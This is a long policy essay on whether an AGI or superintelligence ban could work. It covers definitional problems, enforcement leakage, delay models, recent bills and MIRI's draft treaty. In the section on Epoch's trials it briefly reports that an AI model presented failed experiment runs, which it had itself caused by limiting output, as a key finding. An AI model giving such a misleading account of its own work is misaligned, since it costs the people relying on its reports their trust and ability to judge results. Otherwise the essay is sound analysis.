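# Practical problems with banning AGI research, and which of them are dealbreakers

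## What an AGI ban would prohibit, and who has proposed one

An AGI ban is a law or treaty that forbids building artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. No country has one. The idea has had supporters for at least 25 years, most of whom fear that such a system would escape human control. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills against superintelligence, the stronger kind of system that might follow AGI. Some opponents of a ban think the danger is imaginary. Many others raise practical objections that would apply even if the danger were real. They say that nobody can define what is forbidden, that the work would continue under another name, that violations would go undetected, and that some countries would never sign.

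### The terms

For most of its history AI has been narrow. A narrow system does one task or one family of tasks, such as playing chess or flagging possibly stolen credit cards. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a long survey of proposed responses to the danger, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe AGI as, by contrast, performing at or above the human level "in a wide variety of domains, including novel ones". A program that combined a thousand separately built skills wouldn't qualify if it failed at tasks outside them. In a footnote they add that they treat narrow and general AI as separate categories only for simplicity, and that the real difference may be less clear-cut. That simplification is harmless in a survey, but a criminal statute would have to define the boundary more carefully.

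Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds human ability across nearly all mental work, though even the people who want to ban it are somewhat loose about how much work that covers. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known call for a prohibition, describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The nonprofit's press release for the same campaign, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), instead uses "most cognitive tasks", a much easier threshold to meet. Under either wording, superintelligence is as broad as AGI but more capable.

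Developers make a modern general-purpose model in stages. The first is pre-training, a very large computation on many specialised chips that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it has picked up the patterns in an enormous body of data. Further training runs, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions, solve problems or use tools. Using the model afterwards also takes chips but normally doesn't change its internal numbers. A ban can apply to any of these stages. The British bill, for example, would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

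### What a ban can aim at

The most obvious way to write a ban is to prohibit a kind of system, as in "Nobody may build superintelligence." This rule names what people are afraid of, but enforcement may come too late. Someone has to judge whether a given system is of the prohibited kind, and even its developer may not know until the system exists.

A ban can instead forbid an activity, such as training runs above a certain size or research into particular methods. Inspectors can usually establish what a laboratory did more easily than what its product could do. But the rule will prohibit some work that would never have led to anything dangerous, and miss some that does.

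A ban can also restrict an input, which in practice means chips, because they are physical objects and few firms can make the good ones. The *Summary* of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML supplies the machines TSMC uses to do it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an older proposal by Anthony Berglas to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, and an argument by Gwern Branwen that chip factories are too few and too expensive to hide. They add that Berglas no longer thinks restricting hardware could work. Limits on chips affect everyone who wants chips, for any purpose, and become less effective as researchers learn to get the same results from less hardware.

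Serious proposals mix all of these. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts by banning a kind of system, superintelligence, which no party may develop or deploy. It also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, caps the size of training runs, and puts large groups of chips under supervision, on the grounds that nobody can say when further progress would produce such a system. Anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a prosecutor would never have to prove what the finished system could do. Several of the standard objections are to banning a kind of system, and they need not apply to a ban on an activity or an input.

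### Bans and pauses

A ban has no set end date, while a pause, or moratorium, is a prohibition that its makers intend to lift. People who signed the same statement in 2025 disagree about whether it calls for a ban. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a demand for "a global ban" and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, says in Hardin's release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that might kill everyone. The statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date for meeting them, so it proposes a ban that could be lifted but would stay in place if the conditions were never met.

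The American bill would both prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

A ban is harder to maintain than a pause of a year or two because it has to keep working while hardware gets cheaper, methods improve and governments change. A short pause only has to work against the chips and methods available at the time, and a few violators may not get far before it ends.

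### From relinquishment to prohibition

Sotala and Yampolskiy trace the wish to get rid of thinking machines back to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who called for war to the death against machines before they could destroy humanity. The modern debate starts with Joy (2000). Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* drew attention partly because he was a technologist himself, having co-founded Sun Microsystems. It covered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with robotics including intelligent machines. He considered escape into space and technological shields, rejected them, and concluded that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

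Joy modeled his proposal on the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. But he noted that nuclear technology had separated reasonably well into civil and military uses, and that nuclear tests gave off radioactivity others could measure. The newer technologies had neither advantage. Ideas, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined and can be copied freely. He thought the difficulty of checking compliance would grow in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work, and that companies would have to open their secrets to inspection on an unprecedented scale. He called the problem difficult "but not an unsolvable one".

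The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy in October 2000. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and oversight. In his reply as printed in Communications of the ACM, he also granted that relinquishment at the right level is part of a responsible answer, but said it was hard to decide what level that is. He thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible. Giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology, was also untenable in his view, because competition made it economic suicide to stop. He could accept what Sotala and Yampolskiy call fine-grained relinquishment, which bans some dangerous parts of a technology while general work continues. Joy and Kurzweil were closer than their readers tended to think, since both would forbid something. It remained unclear whether anyone could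 separate the dangerous part of a technology from the rest.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, published as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal at the end of 2014, already contains most of today's practical objections. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt had argued that there is no clear division between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to set criteria had failed. James Hughes thought that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. He also thought biological weapons were a bad precedent for a ban, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology and there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous AGI research. Several writers warned that a laboratory could hide AGI work far more easily than a nuclear programme. A single country that stayed out might be enough for a catastrophe, and restraint by some could encourage others to hurry.

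Having gone through all this, Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not "a viable class of proposals". They gave two grounds: no society had ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect success in future. This is a weaker verdict than it looks. The lack of a precedent shows that a thing is hard or that few have tried it, and in the same survey they supported regulation of AGI, on the ground that many technologies had been brought under international control. They also remarked in passing that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which outsiders might plausibly detect without elaborate surveillance. That remark has aged better than the worry it was meant to qualify. Frontier models now come out of very large training runs on scarce chips, and MIRI builds its whole scheme on the fact. (Sotala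 gave MIRI as his affiliation when the survey appeared, so the institute's name stands on both the dismissal of a ban and the most detailed plan for one.)

The idea reached a wide public on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would be lifted only if scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether both conditions had been met, but a law would have to.

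Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a number of Nobel laureates, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In the poll, 64% said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure seems to include everyone who didn't choose the status quo, perhaps including people with no firm view. The 64% is a better measure of support for waiting, and it is still a majority.

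### Where things stand in December 2026

The fullest text so far is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It has fifteen articles and is partly modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China would sign first and others would join later. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction build it. To make compliance verifiable, the agreement would limit the computation used in a training run, require larger groups of chips to be kept in monitored facilities, track new chips from the factory onward, and restrict research that would make models much more capable or make cheating easier. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. A technical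 body would carry out inspections, protect whistleblowers and adjust the limits as methods change, under a council on which the United States and China would each hold a veto. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out a targeted attack. A member could leave on twelve months' notice.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also said the political will did not exist. MIRI therefore sketches a slower route. It starts with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then adds hotlines and advance notice of big training runs, and ends with binding limits.

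Bills proposing a ban are at an early stage in the United States and Britain, and no such ban is in force anywhere. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on 23 September 2026, and ABC News judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill two weeks earlier as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to back it, but Stan reports that the government does not support it.

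### AGI or superintelligence

All the recent proposals target superintelligence, while much of the older criticism is about AGI. For most purposes this makes little difference. Both terms depend on breadth of ability, so any difficulty in defining AGI also applies to superintelligence. Developers would presumably reach both with the same chips and similar methods, so inspectors would look for the same things and reluctant countries would have the same reasons to stay out. And since nobody can predict how capable the model from the next large training run will be, a law against superintelligence has to stop work some distance short of it, which may well be around AGI or below.

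In public debate, the terms AGI and superintelligence are used almost interchangeably. SiliconANGLE described the 2025 statement as a call to suspend AGI, and Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match people.

A ban on AGI would require a country to give up more than a ban that began well above the human level. It would forbid a product with an enormous market, since a machine that can learn most jobs is worth most of what employers pay in wages. It would also forbid systems only slightly more capable than those people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the American bill would cover existing systems too. A ban with the higher threshold would avoid this objection and face less opposition.

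It would also leave less room for error. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how an AGI might be cheap to copy and might improve its own software quickly. If that's right, a law that permits AGI also permits a workforce that could build superintelligence, perhaps fast and without much new hardware. MIRI's draft shows where this reasoning leads. Although its title describes a ban on superintelligence, it caps training below the amount of computation used for GPT-4, a 2023 model that hardly anyone would call an AGI.

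## When a practical problem is fatal and when it is only costly

Whether a practical problem is fatal to a ban depends on what the ban is for, and people who support a ban want different things from it. A secret laboratory that escapes detection would defeat a ban meant to prevent AGI from ever existing, but it might do little harm to a ban meant to delay AGI by ten years, provided the laboratory works slowly.

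### Three aims

Some supporters want nobody ever to build AGI, or at least superintelligence. The permanent prohibition in the American bill has this aim on its face. It is extremely demanding. The ban has to stop every capable group in every country for as long as anybody remembers how to make the chips, and a single success anywhere ends it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports slowing AI down but thinks a decision never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He adds that nobody will really have that option, because restraint in practice will leak too much. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the companies a ban would stop, though he writes for himself.)

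Others only want delay. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) attributes to the group the view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A ban with this goal can partly succeed. If someone evades it and builds superintelligence in 2038, the ban will still have delayed superintelligence by eight of the intended ten years.

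A third group would allow the technology once agreed conditions are met. The 2025 statement on superintelligence takes this position, as does MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, who say that meeting the conditions could take decades. Someone who evades the ban defeats this aim only by building the technology before scientists know how to build it safely. In effect, the ban has to delay the technology at least until then, and nobody knows how long that will be.

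The wording of a law doesn't show which aim its supporters have. Someone could vote for a permanent ban while expecting it to last fifteen years, and think that delay well worth having.

### Four kinds of problem

Once the aim is fixed, practical problems can be sorted by what it would take to get past them.

A practical problem is a dealbreaker if it would prevent a ban from achieving its aim however the ban was drafted. Copy protection for films has such a problem if its aim is to prevent all pirated copies. Customers must be able to see the film, a camera can record whatever they can see, and one recording is enough to supply everybody. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that this kind of protection has a poor track record. Studios still use it, presumably because they aim to sell films, which only requires stopping most people from pirating them.

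A design flaw rules out one way of writing a ban, but not others. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked effective verification, and the Soviet Union violated it for many years with a huge weapons programme spread across many facilities. The later Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any facility in any member state at short notice, with no right of refusal. Governments were willing to sign that clause, but no member has used it yet, so its effectiveness is untested.

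A problem is costly rather than fatal if a government can overcome it, or live with it, at some expense. For example, the American nuclear regulator can't see from its own offices what power plant operators do all day, so since 1978 it has stationed full-time inspectors at every plant in the country.

Finally, some obstacles are political, meaning that a ban would work if governments wanted it, but they don't. These obstacles can change. Governments had to be persuaded to give up the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly all of them eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) counts it among several agreements that countries reached despite the difficulty. Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck, and thinks it could change dramatically as AI starts to affect people's lives. Even if it doesn't,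 "this will never pass" is a different claim from "this would not work", and people who argue about bans often confuse the two. They are connected only in that a government that expects a ban to fail has less reason to adopt it.

A loophole in a particular bill is a design flaw. To show that it is a dealbreaker, a critic must also show that the obvious repairs fail. A defender of the ban must name the repair and say what burdens it would impose. These burdens add up, so a ban might survive any one of ten costly problems and still be too burdensome with all ten.

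### Why a leaky ban might still work

Defenders of a ban say it would slow AGI down a great deal even if some people broke it and got away with it, because most of what makes AI research fast depends on doing it in the open. A legal company can raise billions from investors, advertise for staff and rent enormous numbers of chips. Its researchers read other people's papers and build their reputations by publishing their own. An illegal project has to do without nearly all of this, and most of the people it would like to hire can find well-paid work that doesn't risk prison.

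Laws against other uses of computers give mixed evidence about how well a ban would work. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), a post by the blogger TsviBT, supposes that the law deters some pupils from breaking into their school's grades database, but also points to the enormous amount of piracy despite laws against it. Piracy is a poor guide to an AGI ban, because one person can do it in a few minutes, whereas building a frontier model still takes an organisation.

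Scher expects that making frontier research a crime would reduce the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. People and firms obey laws partly because they fear getting caught. The work would also carry a stigma, and investors would pull out. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, so there are relatively few to deter. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible.

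The 1% to 10% range is more believable for some violators than for others. Established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek generally obey the law and would mostly stop. Rogue academics might carry on out of conviction, but Scher expects them to progress slowly unless they hit on a new approach. A state that runs a secret project needn't fear its own police. So the range is plausible within a country that means to enforce its law, but nearly useless for one that doesn't. Carlsmith similarly thinks a committed government can deter most illegal research at home, as governments already do with some weapons research, even though the incentives to cheat would be stronger for AI. He is far less confident that one country could check on another.

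Evaders would also run out of work to copy. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind the leader initially gets about 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less left to copy as the gap closes, and it takes twelve months to catch up instead of six. The 81% follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it, but it seems right that the rival would slow down, because following is much easier than leading.

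### How much delay

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the size of the leak. Suppose AGI is T years away at full speed, and that under a ban evasion keeps progress going at a fraction s of that speed. The remaining work then takes T/s years instead of T, so

delay = T/s − T = T(1/s − 1).

Suppose developing AGI would take four years without a ban. If a ban slows the work to a quarter of its normal speed, it takes sixteen years, a delay of twelve. If a ban slows it only to 80% of normal speed, it takes five years, a delay of one. Research continues under both bans, and neither prevents AGI permanently, but the first is much more useful to anyone whose aim is delay.

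Scher's estimate can't be used directly in this formula because it concerns effort, while s is a speed. Research usually slows by less than the cut in resources. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power used for it, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. If the same rule held for research effort as a whole, which is a generous extension, the figures would be as follows.

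| Research effort that continues | Speed (s) | Years until AGI | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.32 | about 13 | about 9 |
| 6.25% | 0.25 | 16 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 40 | 36 |

On these assumptions, Scher's range corresponds to a delay of roughly 9 to 36 years, though this is not a forecast. The early cuts to research effort add very little delay. A ban that eliminates a third of all research effort delays AGI by about a year, and one that eliminates three quarters only doubles the wait. Most of the delay comes from suppressing the last tenth of the research, which is presumably the best hidden.

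The delay is also proportional to T. If AGI is one year away when the ban begins, the twelve years in the example shrink to three, so a later ban delays AGI less even if people obey it equally well.

s would not stay constant either. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and a project with a fixed share of it would double its pace every year, not counting any help from better AI. Limits on chips would have the opposite effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that slower growth in computing power slows progress proportionally. In one scenario, an AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. But the model excludes a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more chips, which is what an evader short of chips would hope for.

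Better methods help evaders in any case. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people would be working on them with fewer chips, but AI systems that do research could speed up progress again. An evader that caught up would still be some way from building AGI, but it would be ahead of the paused leader from then on.

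The formula also counts every year of delay as equally good, but a year is worth much less if nobody uses it for safety work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team behind *AI 2040*, therefore ranks the effort put into safety above the length of the slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the danger. In that paper's scenario, a laboratory that devotes all its computing to safety halves the danger every 2.9 months and needs about 17 months to make the most capable model acceptably safe. If the research were half as productive, it would need nearly three years. The formula leaves out overhang as well, which is the stock of chips and ideas that may pile up during a ban.

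### Who does the remaining work

The formula's most serious omission is that it doesn't account for who makes the progress. If a ban stops only the careful developers, AGI arrives later but may be more dangerous.

Nora Belrose makes this case in the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose expects illegal laboratories to appear in the countries that pause, using chips located abroad to avoid detection and paying much less attention to safety than legal ones. The researchers who care least about safety would join laboratories in countries without a pause, and remote work might let them do so without moving. Safety research would also slow down, because governments would have to approve it. Holden Karnofsky thinks the world is far from ready for dangerous models, but in *We're not ready* he worries that calls for a pause could end in a partial one, with some countries pausing and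 many researchers going elsewhere.

Anthropic has given a similar reason for refusing to stop alone. It said that the option of a pause would be good for the world, but that any slowdown must be worldwide so that the "least cautious" don't catch up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. This belief is convenient for Anthropic, but people with the opposite interest share it. *Mitigating pause failures*, from the campaign group PauseAI, concedes that a pause in one country might result in an uncooperative actor building the first AGI, and proposes a treaty with strong enforcement as the remedy.

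Belrose is clear about the assumption underneath the argument, which is that the pause isn't international and that AI elsewhere keeps improving "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace". In the illustration that might be an s of 0.8. The objection is then very strong, since the ban has gained a year and handed the lead to people who ignore it. If s is 0.1, the least scrupulous may need decades, and others have that long to find them or to learn how to build AGI safely. (Belrose opposes a fully global pause as well, on the separate ground that enforcing it would risk permanent tyranny.)

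Defenders of a leaky ban therefore have to assume that s is low and stays low. Critics have to assume that s is high and that careful developers would make AGI much safer than careless ones would. People tend to leave the critics' second assumption unstated, but it matters at least as much as how leaky the ban is.

Carlsmith uses made-up numbers to discuss the incentives of two rival countries, and the same numbers can be used to compare a ban with racing. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your own country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If q is the chance that a rival rushes ahead and builds it first despite a ban, the risk under the ban is 60% times q plus 10% times (1 − q), which is below 50% as long as q is below 0.8. Even a ban that fails three times out of four would therefore carry less extinction risk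 than racing. But if your own country's developers were careful enough to lower their risk to 15%, and the other figures stayed the same, the ban would have to succeed more than nine times out of ten to be safer than racing.

People who agree with MIRI that nobody currently knows how to build superintelligence safely should accept a ban even if a fair amount of research evades it, because in their view little is lost when a reckless developer replaces a careful one. But if someone thinks the leading laboratories would probably build it safely, they should insist on a ban that almost no research can evade.

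## Whether general intelligence can be defined

Many critics think a ban on AGI would fail before anyone tried to enforce it. They argue that a law has to identify what it forbids, and nobody agrees on what makes an intelligence general. They conclude that no law can identify AGI, so a ban would mean whatever a court or ministry wanted.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Pei Wang calls it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in the same article and says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems require different abilities, and some abilities interfere with others. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term.

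Gopnik may well be right about minds, but this is only a small problem for a ban. Supporters of a ban fear a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and such a machine could exist whether it had one general faculty or many specialised ones. Wang is right too, but a law needs only one definition that is good enough.

### The main definitions

The term AGI caught on around 2000 among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks such as chess. They used it to describe a goal, so nobody needed to say exactly what would count as AGI. Later definitions use quite different measures.

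The most abstract is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They avoided using people as the yardstick because they considered human intelligence "far too limited", as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Their definition concerns an agent, π, acting in an environment, μ, which can be anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale that stops at 1. The agent's intelligence is then

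Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. An agent gets a high score by doing well almost everywhere.

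Nobody can calculate this score, because no program can calculate K. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that finds and generates the first environment with a K above a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the environment far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the environment's K. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper on the same idea, Legg and Hutter hoped that more tractable measures of complexity would lead to practical tests. Even with such a test, a legislature would have to decide what score counts as AGI, because the formula has no threshold.

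Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more practical scheme in 2023, which classifies systems as narrow or general and grades them by performance, from "No AI" and "Emerging" up to "Superhuman". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. According to *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people mean by AGI.

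The word "skilled" makes this a demanding standard. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers don't fill most jobs with randomly selected people. But Scientific American notes that Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general, or how to measure the human level. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of the mental abilities an AGI should match, but says existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare models robustly with people.

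*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does name the tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and measures them with tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for up to 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. As of August 2026, the project's website listed no newer model.

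Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent at all, whatever its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the simple average with one that penalises uneven abilities, which reduces GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24% on the same test results.

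As a legal threshold, the 100% mark would also be easy to stay under. A developer could keep a system at 90% for ever by building it deaf, and deafness wouldn't make it much less dangerous. (Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure progress, not to write a statute.)

François Chollet thinks tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard the new tasks were. The ARC-AGI tests are based on this idea. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, gives people and models unfamiliar games and counts the actions they need to complete each level. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored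 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That settles the matter only if efficiency at these games is the same as efficiency at learning in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test of this sort may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

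Finally, some definitions are economic. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Expert surveys often ask instead about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard because the machines only have to match people. Some forecasters define their target by its effect on the whole economy. Such a definition is useless for a ban because a government would learn that it had failed to prevent AGI only after AGI had transformed the economy.

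The Remote Labor Index is a rough gauge of models' progress by the economic standard. It measures the share of real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, that an AI agent completes at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

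### Judging the models of late 2026

The difference between these definitions began to matter in practice on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that when people look back on the moment AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

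Others disagreed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't, and promised to eat a hat if there weren't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but added that it was "sort of" here.

The research group Epoch AI has been giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the top score in the October round, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues call that "still a failed task", because every piece of work would have gone back for revision or been rejected. When Astra ran a small experiment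 on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but designed a graph too cluttered to read easily. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

In November Epoch tested six models, including newer ones from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

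These results make the models look slightly worse than they are. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch may also hold its own researchers to a higher standard than the median skilled adult would meet. Still, the tasks are ordinary office work, and the models can't yet do them unsupervised.

The table sets this evidence against the main definitions.

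| Definition | What it takes to be AGI | Do the best models of late 2026 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | No threshold | No answer, since nobody can compute the score |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Median skilled adult on most tasks ("Competent") | Unclear; the 2025 update of the levels put models one level lower, at "Emerging" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | 100% across ten abilities | Probably not; GPT-5 had 57% in 2025 and newer models have no published score |
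| Chollet's learning efficiency, as ARC-AGI-3 measures it | Learning new games as efficiently as people | Yes, for this kind of game |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No, judging by Epoch's trials and the Remote Labor Index |
| Brockman's personal judgement | Unstated | Yes |

The same models would therefore be legal under some definitions and illegal under others. Brockman and Walsh might well agree about everything Astra can and can't do, but they disagree about which abilities matter and how much weakness a general intelligence may have.

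### Disagreement, borderline cases and hidden abilities

The claim that AGI can't be defined runs together three difficulties, and a lawmaker would have to deal with each differently.

The most familiar problem is that people disagree about the concept. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues that the term harms science. People who use the same word assume they share a goal when they don't. A vague goal also makes for bad experiments. If nobody has said what a system must do, no result can show that it failed, and researchers can present a good benchmark score as evidence of "understanding" or "imagination". Commercial incentives then help decide which goals the field pursues. OpenAI's definition, for instance, reduces a scientific and social question to economic value.

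The word "general" has the same problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning. A system may be general because it does many different tasks, because developers could train it for any task, because it handles data it has never seen, or because it accepts both text and images. Most researchers who rely on the word don't define it. Developers can also use a tool's generality as an excuse not to decide yet what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to replace its single goal with many specific ones.

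This is a persuasive criticism of research, and the excitement over Astra's score on a set of games is a good example of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have in mind. It is less of a problem for a ban. They compare AGI with privacy, which some scholars regard as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people disagree about it because they want different things and not just because they are confused. Countries still have privacy laws, which specify in some detail what organisations may do with personal data without settling what privacy is. A ban could likewise list the abilities it covers without using the word AGI.

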